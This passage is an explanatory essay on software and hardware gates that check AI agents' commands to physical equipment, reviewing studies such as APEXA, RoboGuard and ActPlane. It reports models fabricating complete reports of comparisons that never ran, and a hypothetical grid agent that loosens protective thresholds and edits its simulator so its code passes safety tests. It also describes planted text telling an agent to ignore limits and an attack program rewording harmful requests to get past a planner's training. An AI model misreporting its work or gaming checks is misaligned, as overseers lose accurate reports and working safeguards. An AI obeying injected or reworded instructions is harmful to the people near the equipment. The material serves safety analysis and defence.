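Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared the same safety rules in code and in a model's instructions. APEXA is an agent system at the Advanced Photon Source that mainly analyses X-ray data but can also move motors. It does so through EPICS, control software common at large physics facilities. Before a motor command goes out, a server program makes five checks:

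- The target is within the software limits.
- The limit switches allow the move.
- The move covers no more than half of the motor's range.
- The speed is within bounds.
- A continuous movement, or jog, doesn't last too long.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios that should all end in a refusal. They included requests for out-of-range positions, contradictory commands, and planted text telling the agent to ignore the limits. The researchers ran each scenario on a simulated motor controller with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and smaller GPT-5-mini. With the checks in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. With the rules only in a prompt of about 700 tokens (word fragments), 15 did, including at least one from every model. Nine of the 15 were moves of more than half the range, four were targets out of range, one involved planted text, and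 one involved several motors moving at once.

This is good evidence against relying on a prompt, since even a 7.5 per cent failure rate would be far too high for expensive equipment. The code checks' score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. They give the same result with no language model connected, so running them with four models amounts to testing five fixed rules on 50 cases. Every scenario called for a refusal, so a gate that blocked all motor commands would also have scored zero. Unlike the ion-trap tests, which included 631 legitimate scripts, the suite can't show how often the checks would block legitimate commands. For example, on a stage with 100 mm of travel, the half-range rule would refuse a move from 10 to 70 mm even if the whole path was clear.

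Tripathi and colleagues also found that models reported work that had never happened. The service that connects APEXA to the models could silently drop a command. When asked to compare two calibrations, models returned complete reports, with tables and file sizes, although no comparison had run. If a model tries to call a tool and none runs, APEXA now withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, APEXA reports that nothing was executed.

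A gate at the motor would miss this kind of failure because no command reaches the gate. APEXA's check can also miss failures, because it establishes only that a program ran. Some programs that fit a crystal structure to the data can report success while returning almost the same values they started with.

### What a gate refuses in ordinary use

A chemistry experiment at the University of Toronto shows how a gate works when nobody is deliberately trying to trigger it. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent based on Claude Opus 5 to an instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies the molecules in them. The agent chose the order for injecting 28 samples and which ones to repeat. A researcher first approved the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections, then separately switched on the agent's ability to act.

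The agent made 465 tool calls in the main part of the work, and the software refused or postponed 12 of them, about 2.6 per cent. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission. The agent then posted a request for the researcher to review. The other 11 were more routine:

- Three repeated an identical call.
- Three concerned samples already in the queue.
- Two came while another session was using the instrument.
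- Two tried to create a campaign that already existed.
- One arrived when the queue was full.

The agent then worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples. These refusals kept the work orderly, and there is no sign that any of them prevented an accident. They also provide little evidence of how the gate would handle a real emergency. The researchers never used the emergency stop, and the checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

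The only change that bypassed the approval process came from a person. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every sample and wanted 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record. This did no harm here, but it shows that anyone or anything able to edit the stored limit can bypass approval.

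### How close were the checks to the hardware?

Most of these checks were ordinary software near the device, and none of the four papers gives a safety integrity level for them.

| System | Where the main checks run | What they are for | How the researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion trap, Wang and colleagues | A program between the agent and the control server | Mistakes by the agent, including those caused by misleading text | Attack scripts on live control electronics, without ions |
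| X-ray mirrors | The machine's control software, with a separate PLC for the vacuum | Calls beyond the agent's permissions and actions that break an interlock | Normal work on a real machine |
| APEXA, Tripathi and colleagues | The server program that sends motor commands | Unsafe motor movements | Provocative requests on a simulated controller |
| Chemistry, Liu and colleagues | The agent's server and the instrument's computer | Unapproved, repeated or conflicting requests | Normal work on a real instrument |

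The strongest limits didn't depend on the software that checked the agent's commands. At Duke, the agent had no connection to the atom oven, so it couldn't have turned the oven on even if the gate had failed completely. In the mirror laboratory, the PLC would still have controlled the vacuum if the workstation's permission system had made an error. The other limits depended on the relevant program running correctly and on every command passing through it.

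The mirror machine's interlocks also apply to people using the operator panels, whereas APEXA's checks apply only to commands that go through its own server. The ion-trap gate has the same limitation as APEXA, which Wang and colleagues reduce by giving the agent a network connection that leads only to the gate.

Du and colleagues describe a check that can be bypassed because it covers only one route to a motor. In one of their tools at the Advanced Photon Source, a queue handles one operation at a time and blocks an agent's attempt to move a motor during a scan. But the queue can't detect a command from another program, or an operator moving the same motor by hand. They recommend requiring every agent, script and person at a screen to hold a lock before moving anything, and placing that lock as close as possible to the point where all their commands meet.

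The ion trap's gate can simulate a whole script before any of it runs and add up effects over many steps. A circuit at the laser would receive only one setting at a time, so it couldn't tell whether the complete sequence was acceptable, but it could enforce a maximum power even if the gate failed. The two would work well together. By contrast, the filters on robot motion described earlier have to respond many times a second, so they can't wait for a long simulation.

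### A proposal for common tests

Each group wrote its own tests, so their gates are hard to compare. *Proposal*, a post on a forum for users of the robot software ROS, suggests a shared way of testing limits at the actuator. The idea comes from Keith Gariepy, an engineer who is building a small circuit board between a robot's controller and its actuators that trims commands that exceed a limit.

The manufacturer or laboratory would first write the limits and stopping behaviour in a standard file. A test program would then send normal, excessive and malformed commands to the board and record its output. Anyone could rerun the tests and compare the logs, which would include the board's response times and whether it froze.

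So far this approach is an idea with an early prototype. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Sentinel*, describes a bench demonstration that keeps an actuator between 10 and 170 degrees. The board has no safety rating or certification, and the project still aims to have an outside laboratory reproduce the results. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) announces plans to develop safety evaluations with laboratories and manufacturers.

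A commenter on the ROS forum suggests tests that would be useful for any of the gates above. The first is to try sending commands by another route, because most of the failures the commenter sees come from a way around the gate rather than a weakness in it. Testers should also stop the checking program to see whether commands still get through, and repeat the tests at high speed, since a limit that holds at 10 commands a second may fail at 200. The commenter also wants them to report how often violations occur in normal operation, as a baseline for the stress tests. The ion-trap campaign looked for other routes and included ordinary scripts, while APEXA's motor tests did neither.

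In *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, Gariepy also asks whether needless stops would tempt people to bypass the board. Partly for that reason, the board trims an excessive command by default instead of rejecting it. The Toronto researcher's change to the injection limit was a mild example of the same temptation.

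## Which harmful commands pass every check?

The recipe that produced a bad mirror broke no rule, because nothing in the machine's records showed that the carbon rate was wrong. Every gate can fail like this, however reliable its hardware, and the reason takes only three steps:

1. A gate's decision depends only on its record, meaning the commands it has received, its sensor readings and its stored limits.
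2. Some harmless situation and some harmful situation produce the same record.
3. The gate therefore makes the same decision in both, so it either passes a harmful command or refuses a harmless one.

Choosing at random wouldn't help. A gate that passed the command with probability q would err with probability q when the command is harmful and 1 − q when it is harmless, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

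The argument fails for a machine whose record always differs between harmful and harmless cases. On a press, the guard switch gives one reading when the guard is open and another when it is closed, so an interlock can separate those two cases perfectly. Step 2 is therefore a factual claim that designers have to check for each machine and each kind of harm.

### Two patients, one rate

Suppose the infusion pumps now hold morphine, and the agent orders 2 milligrams an hour for each of two patients recovering from surgery. The hospital's hard limit is higher, so both pumps accept the order. One patient has taken a sedative brought from home and told nobody. Morphine and many sedatives both slow breathing, and together they can stop it. The pumps have no breathing sensors, so their records for the two patients are identical.

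Which decision is better depends on how common such patients are and how bad each error is. Let p be the share of harmful cases among all those with this record, H the cost of passing a harmful command, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Passing costs pH per patient on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H).

If the hospital considers a breathing emergency 200 times as bad as leaving a patient in pain, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. The pump could also compromise by halving the rate. Suppose that this costs 20 units for a patient on the sedative and 0.3 for anyone else, where one unit is the cost of leaving one patient in pain. The totals for 1,000 patients are then:

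| Patients on the sedative | Pass the order | Refuse it | Halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 999 | 320 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 990 | 497 |

If one patient in 1,000 might stop breathing at the ordered rate, the pump should still deliver it. If ten might, the pump should halve the rate, although the other 990 then get less pain relief than they need. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, no setting suits every patient, because the pump has to treat them all alike.

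The share p also depends on the upstream system. If the agent always asks about other drugs before it orders morphine, fewer dangerous orders reach the pump, and passing morphine orders becomes the better choice. An attacker who knows which patient is on the sedative can raise p by ordering morphine for that patient alone. All of the attacker's orders are then harmful, and a limit chosen for the average patient gives no protection against them.

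An oxygen sensor on the finger would distinguish the two patients only after one of them had begun to breathe too slowly. Designers can add measurements like this for the dangers they have thought of.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues strongly for fixed checks outside the model but acknowledges the same limit. Such checks can guarantee that an agent never carries out a forbidden action, but they can't prevent harm through permitted actions, just as email permissions can't stop an authorized user from sending a harmful email.

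### What a monitor can enforce

A gate that remembers earlier commands can enforce more rules than one that judges each command separately. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out a limit on what a gate with such memory can enforce. He considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it before a step that would break a rule.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce a rule only if every violation shows in a finite stretch of a single run. Let P be the set of runs that obey the rule, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. The condition is:

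If σ is not in P, then for some i, no continuation of σ[..i] is in P.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. The condition applies because the monitor has access only to the run so far, so it can't compare that run with others. It also can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before then.

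"The pump never delivers more than 40 milligrams in 24 hours" meets the condition. Once the total goes over 40, the record proves the violation, and nothing the pump does later can undo it. The monitor needs some memory to enforce such a rule, but usually not much. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after reading a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

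The rule "the patient eventually gets pain relief" doesn't meet the condition, because relief could still come after any finite wait, so no such wait proves a violation. The rule "the dose must not depend on the patient's insurance" doesn't meet it either. To prove a violation, the monitor would have to compare the agent's order with what it would have ordered for the same patient with different insurance, and that run never happened.

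When a monitor can't enforce the rule designers want, it can enforce a stricter one, chosen so that any run that obeys it also obeys the original. For example, a pump that never delivered morphine would never combine it with an unreported sedative. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case all of them.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold commands back and insert its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker give the example of a program that must write an audit record if it does anything at all. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because the program's first action breaks the rule until the record arrives. Their monitor signals to the program that each action has been carried out, but holds the actions back until the program writes the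 record. If the record never comes, none of the actions take effect.

The same method could work for a mirror recipe, with a gate holding the whole recipe until it contains a step to close every gas valve it opens. But Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't hold back an action whose effect depends on timing or on a response from outside, and most commands to actuators are like that. An agent moving a robot arm has to find out where the arm went before choosing the next movement. Delaying a dose of norepinephrine by ten minutes changes the treatment. The monitor may also lack a secret key that an inserted action requires, so a gate without the nurse's key couldn't add a signed order.

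Some events are beyond any monitor's control. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

The monitor can enforce the login rule because it can block the login, even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because the fourth tick without a delivery breaks the rule and the monitor can't stop the clock. Halting the system wouldn't produce a delivery either. Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if it can prevent the last event in every violation. For rules written as simple state machines, a computer can check this in advance, so designers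 can find out whether a gate could enforce a given rule.

This result explains why gates enforce rules about machines more easily than rules about people. A gate can prevent a pump from exceeding a set rate, but it can at best detect that a patient's blood pressure has fallen below 50. If the pump holds norepinephrine, halting it may even cause that fall.

It also shows what would help the patient who took the sedative. If a nurse scanned the sedative at the bedside when giving it, the pump could receive a record of the dose. The pump couldn't prevent that dose, but it could refuse high rates of morphine for the next eight hours, much as the monitor blocks logins after a failure. If the patient takes a tablet from a coat pocket, the dose isn't recorded, and none of these monitors can respond.

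### Five kinds of harm within the limits

The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* says that existing methods handle collisions and excessive force well, and that this problem is mostly independent of the AI model in charge. That is optimistic given how many collisions remained in the tests of robot filters, but gates are best at this kind of problem. They are much weaker against commands that respect every physical limit. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the robotics researcher Zachary Ravichandran warns that even reasonable instructions can lead to harm. At least five kinds of harmful behaviour can pass the checks.

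An agent can pursue the wrong goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the safety tests. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. If the agent has permission to edit these files, every change passes an access check. Fixing the thresholds in hardware that the agent can't write to would stop it from loosening them, but it would still earn reward for the wrong thing. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually rule out any one failure after finding it, but there are too many possible failures to list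 in advance.

An agent can have the right goal and act on the wrong object. Suppose someone asks a laboratory robot to throw away last week's samples. The robot instead takes the neighbouring rack, which holds the only specimens from a patient with a rare disease. Its path, speed and grip are all normal, so the gate allows the action. A barcode reader on the gripper could catch the mistake, provided the racks have barcodes and the gate has the correct list of racks to discard.

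Harm can build up from many small steps. Suppose the pump lets the agent give 1 milligram of extra morphine every ten minutes. If it always does, the patient receives 144 milligrams in a day. The gate would catch this by keeping a running total, as long as changing the syringe or restarting the pump doesn't reset it. But the danger depends on how much of the drug is in the body, which the total doesn't measure. If two patients receive a drug at the same constant rate and one clears it a third as fast, that patient ends up with three times as much of it in the blood, even though the pump records the same total for both.

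Harm can also be spread across several devices. One pump might deliver morphine while another delivers a sedative, each within the limit for its own drug. The hospital's equipment has the information needed to detect the dangerous combination, but no single pump has all of it. Schneider mentions giving each computer in a distributed system its own monitor, which reduces communication and means that each computer's rules depend only on that computer. This makes sense for rules about one device, but a rule about the combination needs a monitor that receives data from both pumps, and therefore a network connection that can fail.

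Failing to act can be just as harmful. If a patient's blood pressure drops and the agent waits for a laboratory result before raising the norepinephrine dose, it sends the pump no command for the gate to block.

### Which unsafe commands can a gate refuse?

Engineers can look for such problems systematically with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst lists every command a controller can give and identifies when each would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions.

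Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. An aircraft's brake command is necessary on landing and dangerous during take-off. The handbook notes that engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. Every command that a well-designed machine accepts is therefore safe in some situations, and a gate that examines only the command can't determine whether the current situation is one of them.

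Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Their example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, and a gate that can only refuse commands would help with some of the cases:

| What makes the command unsafe | Example | Would refusing help? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | No braking after landing | No, because there is no command to refuse |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | Braking during a normal take-off | Yes, if the gate can distinguish take-off from landing |
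| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too late after touchdown | Only if it comes too early, since refusing a late command adds to the delay |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed enough | Only if it lasts too long, or if ending it takes a separate command that the gate can refuse |

A command that is unsafe as given may still be better than none. The handbook lists braking too weakly after landing as unsafe, but a gate that refused weak braking would leave the aircraft with no braking.

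A gate that can insert commands could cover some of the missing and late ones. It would need a sensor that shows when an action is due and a rule for choosing the action. Braking an aircraft after touchdown may be simple enough for this, but treating low blood pressure isn't. A gate programmed to raise the dose whenever the pressure fell would have repeated the controller's mistake with the pig that probably needed blood.

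Designers can sometimes prevent the harm from a missing command by having a gate block a different command. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* analyse a chemical reactor in which the hazard is having catalyst inside while no water flows through the condenser. A gate that can only block commands can't make the controller open the water valve, but a gate on the catalyst valve can keep that valve closed until a sensor detects flowing water. This prevents the hazard when the water command is missing, late or in the wrong order. It doesn't help if the water stops after the catalyst is in the reactor, because someone or something then has to act.

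### Can any rule fully capture harm?

The pump failed because it lacked a fact. Robin Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) argues that rules about harm fail for a deeper reason, which is that nobody can completely specify harm for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) concludes that AI systems also need physical bounds on speed, force and reach that don't depend on software.

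Young's argument uses information theory. Let O stand for whether a case is harmful, and let H(O), its entropy, measure the uncertainty about that in bits. (This H is unrelated to the cost H in the pump example.) I is the specification, which is easiest to interpret here as its verdict on each case. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much the verdict reduces the uncertainty. Young's theorem states that whenever H(O) is greater than zero,

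I(O; I) < H(O).

The specification always leaves some uncertainty about harm. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source, and from the assumption that harm is external to the specification.

These two premises don't establish the strict inequality. By definition,

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O|I),

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. The two sides of Young's inequality are equal if nothing remains, and that can happen with something external. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and a reliable wire reports the result. The coin is external and has one bit of entropy, and the report contains the whole bit. The data processing inequality allows this too, because it only rules out a gain in information.

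The theorem therefore needs the extra premise that the same verdict sometimes accompanies harm and sometimes doesn't. If "external" means that harm depends on information the specification lacks, the theorem is true but only restates its premise. Applying the theorem to a particular machine still requires showing that the premise holds for it, which is the same as establishing step 2 of the argument about gates.

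It does hold for the morphine pump. If 1 per cent of patients have taken the sedative, H(O) is about 0.081 bits. The pump's record is the same whether or not a patient has taken it, so I(O; I) is zero. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. A blood test that found 90 per cent of the sedative users, with no false alarms, would raise the ratio from 0 to about 0.86. But the ratio doesn't measure how bad the harm is. It would be the same if the sedative caused only mild nausea, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

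One objection to Young is that people can define harm formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a definition for use in safety specifications, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition attempts to be precise where earlier ones, as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) recounts, ran into serious problems.

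The definition still leaves people to choose the default. Refusing morphine to the patient who took no sedative is a harm if the default is recovery without pain, but not if the default is untreated pain. The definition also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and Schneider's monitors have no information about alternative runs. A gate could try to calculate the alternative from a model of the patient, but the model would have to include the sedative, and even a perfect definition of harm wouldn't let the pump detect which patient had taken it.

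Marklund and colleagues have a different argument for why complete specification is so hard. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed goal and judges its actions only by their outcomes. Under their assumptions, the information that designers must supply to make the goal safe is at least

(1/a) × D.

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Any given safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designers need a long list of alternatives, with roughly 1/a entries. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

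The main version of this result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, which is unrealistic. The paper also considers the case where similar outcomes form groups of equal value, and argues that the list stays very long even then. But it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and people generalise about harm all the time. For example, someone who knows that crushing a hand is bad doesn't need a separate entry for each hand.

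### Is a force limit any different?

A physical bound is also an incomplete rule about harm. Whoever sets a robot's force limit has to decide how much force is too much, and that depends on what the robot touches and holds. A push that is harmless on a shoulder can injure an eye, and a robot holding a knife needs very little force to do damage. Knowing that the force stayed under the limit therefore leaves some uncertainty about harm, so Young's inequality applies to the limit as well as to a written rule.

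Young replies that a bound can limit the consequences of an error without removing the uncertainty behind it. For example, if the loaded warehouse cart weighs 100 kilograms, its kinetic energy, mv²/2, is 112.5 joules at 1.5 m/s and 12.5 joules at 0.5 m/s. Lowering its maximum speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s therefore cuts the energy it can bring to a collision to a ninth, whether it hits a box or a person, and whether its AI misread the camera image or the instruction.

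In the pump calculation, a bound reduces the harm done by passing a harmful command. If a lower maximum rate cut that harm from 200 units to 20, refusing would become the better choice once 4.8 per cent of cases were harmful, rather than 0.5 per cent. The gate would still misjudge the same patients, but its errors would be less serious and there would be less reason to refuse everyone else. However, patients who need more morphine would be worse off under the lower maximum.

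Marklund and colleagues provide some indirect support for bounds. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough to design a goal that does some good, provided something limits how hard the agent pursues it. However, their limit keeps the agent's behaviour close to a harmless starting point, which a cap on motor speed doesn't do, since an agent with a slow cart can still plan very effectively.

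A bound also limits harm only when the harm grows with the bounded quantity. A cart that brings the wrong medicine to a ward does the same damage whether it moves fast or slowly. A cap on norepinephrine can worsen the harm from a failure to act by preventing the agent or a nurse from giving enough. A robot can throw away the wrong rack of specimens while staying within its limits on speed and force.

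## Can the gate be given enough context to judge intent?

Designers can give a gate more information by adding a sensor, writing another rule, or having an AI model interpret the scene. Each lets the gate distinguish more cases but also makes the gate harder to check.

An interlock with three yes-or-no inputs has 8 possible combinations, so a tester can try them all. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576. A computer can still run through those, but nobody can work out the right answer for each by hand. If the input is a camera image or a patient's notes, testers can only try samples. Formal verification wouldn't help there, because nobody can write an exact rule for "this patient has probably taken a sedative".

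More context can still help. In the morphine example, 10 of 1,000 patients are on the sedative. Suppose a second AI model reads the nurses' notes before the pump accepts an order, and that it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous orders and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the others. It misses one patient, which counts as 200 units of harm, and leaves about 50 in pain, at 1 unit each, for a total of about 250. Passing every order would cause 2,000 units of harm, and halving every rate would cause 497.

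But the second model has to catch the orders that the agent got wrong, and its average score doesn't measure how well it does that. If the agent has already held back every order where the notes clearly mention a sedative, the ten it missed are the hard ones. A second model reading the same notes might catch only two of them, and the total would rise to about 1,650. A blood test would do better, because its errors don't depend on how either model reads the notes.

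### A robot guard that writes its own rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard called RoboGuard that combines a language model with an ordinary checking program. The designer gives it a few general rules. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of areas and the objects in them. The guard's language model reads the rules and the map and writes specific rules for the current scene. If a person is standing in region 2, for example, it might write

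always not goto(region_2).

The guard joins all its rules into one condition, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". The checking program goes through the robot's plan step by step. If the plan meets the condition, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes behaviour that meets it. The guard's model never receives the user's request, so a user can't word a request to make the model drop a rule.

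The tests used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, each in three simulated environments. An attack program reworded them to get past the planning model's training. The robot's planner complied with 92.3 per cent of the attempts without the guard and 2.3 per cent with it. When the attack program could also read the guard's internal state, 5.2 per cent succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, the guard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

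It also let every safe task through, but there were only ten, and all involved finding objects or inspecting harmless areas. That is little evidence about false refusals, which are most likely when a legitimate task resembles a dangerous one.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking program always obeys the rules it receives. The failures therefore came from the language model, which sometimes wrote the wrong rules or left one out. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Making the model reason step by step before it wrote the rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent in one set of tests.

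The planner and the guard both ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models would probably write better rules, but if one model does both jobs, the guard may miss the same dangers as the planner. The guard also relies on the map. In one real-world test, the robot received an order to find a person and run into them. The map showed nobody at first, so the guard let the robot explore. The guard wrote a rule to protect the person only after the robot detected them, so it would not have written that rule for someone the sensors missed.

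### Do models notice danger in an ordinary request?

Many safety tests give a robot's AI an instruction that is harmful in itself. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) contains 8,100 such instructions and found the models it tested highly vulnerable. Judging context is harder for a gate, because the request may be reasonable in itself and dangerous only because of the scene.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests this harder case. For example, bringing someone a drink is a legitimate task that becomes hazardous near electrical equipment. Some of the hazards develop during the task. The model has to decide whether to continue, change what it is doing or ask a person for help, and it has to explain the risk and give its next action. The benchmark scores these parts both separately and jointly, and it exposed deficiencies across sixteen models. Scoring the explanation is useful because a robot that stops for the wrong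 reason will probably also stop when it shouldn't.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested how well models detect unsafe actions by household robots and found that more information can make detection worse. The models did best with five video frames a second. They missed brief hazards with fewer frames, and extra frames added noise. At five frames a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 32 cm between frames. A model like this could signal a robot to slow down near a child, but the robot would still need a faster filter to keep its distance.

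### ActPlane: the agent writes, the operating system enforces

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,361 written instructions for coding agents from 64 software projects. Software could in principle check 83 per cent of them by watching what the agent does to files, programs and the network. But only 26.4 per cent of those were specific enough to enforce as written. "Run the full test suite before committing", for instance, doesn't name the command that runs the tests. To enforce the other 73.6 per cent, a gate would need information about the project or the current task.

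The agent usually has that knowledge, so ActPlane lets the agent write the rule. For a project written in Go, the rule blocks any commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Go file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this on every program the agent starts, and it can do so without any information about why the tests matter.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules on 190 simulated runs, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, while three checks that only watched the agent's tool calls detected 34 to 40 per cent. It also mishandled 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly a quarter. In 17 of those, the rule was too broad. Rules that were too narrow let violations through.

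After each violation the agent had failed to correct, the researchers showed the evidence to the model that wrote the rules and let it revise the rule once. The revisions fixed 26 of the 28 failures. But they reran only those 28 runs, so the results don't show whether the revised rules also blocked more legitimate work.

ActPlane explains each refusal to the agent. Without the explanations, agents corrected 27 of the 114 violations instead of 86. But the number of compliant runs handled wrongly also fell, from 18 to 1, perhaps because an agent is more likely to act on a mistaken explanation than on a bare error message.

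In Zheng and colleagues' system, an agent can add rules but can't remove or weaken those loaded before it starts. The researchers claim that only the preloaded rules give strong protection, since a compromised agent could write none of its own. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules an AI wrote in advance prevented 74 per cent of the unsafe behaviour.

This arrangement would also suit machines. Each could have a fixed limit that context could only make stricter. A misjudged scene would then cause a false refusal but could never raise the limit. In NVIDIA's forklift system, by contrast, an AI can switch protection off based on its count of the people nearby. But even a stricter limit can do harm on some machines, such as the norepinephrine pump.

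### Three devices asked to recognise a purpose

Governments and manufacturers have already tried to make some devices refuse a forbidden use. The same problem arises when a person operates these devices directly, since a person's purpose is just as hard to detect as an AI agent's.

| Device | What it can observe | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Its position, and a map of restricted zones | Whether the pilot has permission, and what the flight is for |
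| 3D printer | The shape and size of the object in the file | Whether the object is a gun part, and what it is for |
| Desktop DNA synthesiser | The sequence of letters, and who has logged in | What the DNA does, and why the user wants it |

Drones are the easiest case. In 2013 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, began using software to keep its drones away from airports. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot and would not enter them. Such a rule is simple to test. But an airport surveyor and a hobbyist taking photographs may be at the same coordinates, so DJI had to unlock zones for pilots who could show they had permission. The map also has to be updated with temporary zones, such as those around stadiums and wildfires.

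On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warning zones based on official data, after making a similar change in Europe the year before (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see a warning and decide whether to fly on.

 heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* lists airports, power plants and the White House among the places affected. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had never required manufacturers to block such flights, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*. DJI had done it voluntarily and now considered Remote ID an adequate replacement. Remote ID is a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position, so it can help the authorities find a pilot but doesn't stop the flight.

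Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that a few days before the change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The new policy can't have caused that collision, but the collision shows the harm that can result when the decision rests with the pilot.

**3D printers** have a harder task, because they have to classify an object from its shape. Under New York's law, software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse any design that is too similar. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching technology, who calls it mature and ready for this use, and the head of a 3D-printing trade association that supports the legislation, who says it wouldn't work. Critics worry that printers would refuse harmless pipes, and *California Enacts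 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a weapon.

Even an accurate detector would refuse many harmless objects if gun parts are rare. Suppose 1 print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of gun parts and 99 per cent of harmless objects. In a million jobs, it would stop 99 of the 100 gun parts and refuse 9,999 harmless objects, or about 100 for every gun part. These figures are invented, but they show why a standard for such software needs a limit on false refusals as well as a minimum catch rate.

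New York's governor signed the law on 27 May 2026. According to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, a working group has a year to recommend standards, the state then has nine months to publish rules, and the rules take effect a year later, in 2029 at the earliest. The requirement can be delayed further if the group finds that the technology isn't feasible yet.

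California's law, signed on 26 September 2026, depends on a standard that doesn't exist yet. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state to check every quarter from July 2027 whether the standards body ASTM International has published one. If a standard shows that blocking is feasible, the state has two years to issue its own requirements, and a ban on selling printers that don't meet them starts a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), had a fixed start date in December 2029.

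The California law also exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry. A prop gun and a working one can have similar shapes, so the law relies on who owns the printer and what they use it for, neither of which is in the file.

A Washington State bill to put blocking software in 3D printers died in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). A separate bill, which Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes as centred on intent, became law. It regulates the manufacture of guns and the digital blueprints for them, but not the printers. Courts can use messages, purchases and witnesses to establish intent, whereas software in a printer can examine only the file.

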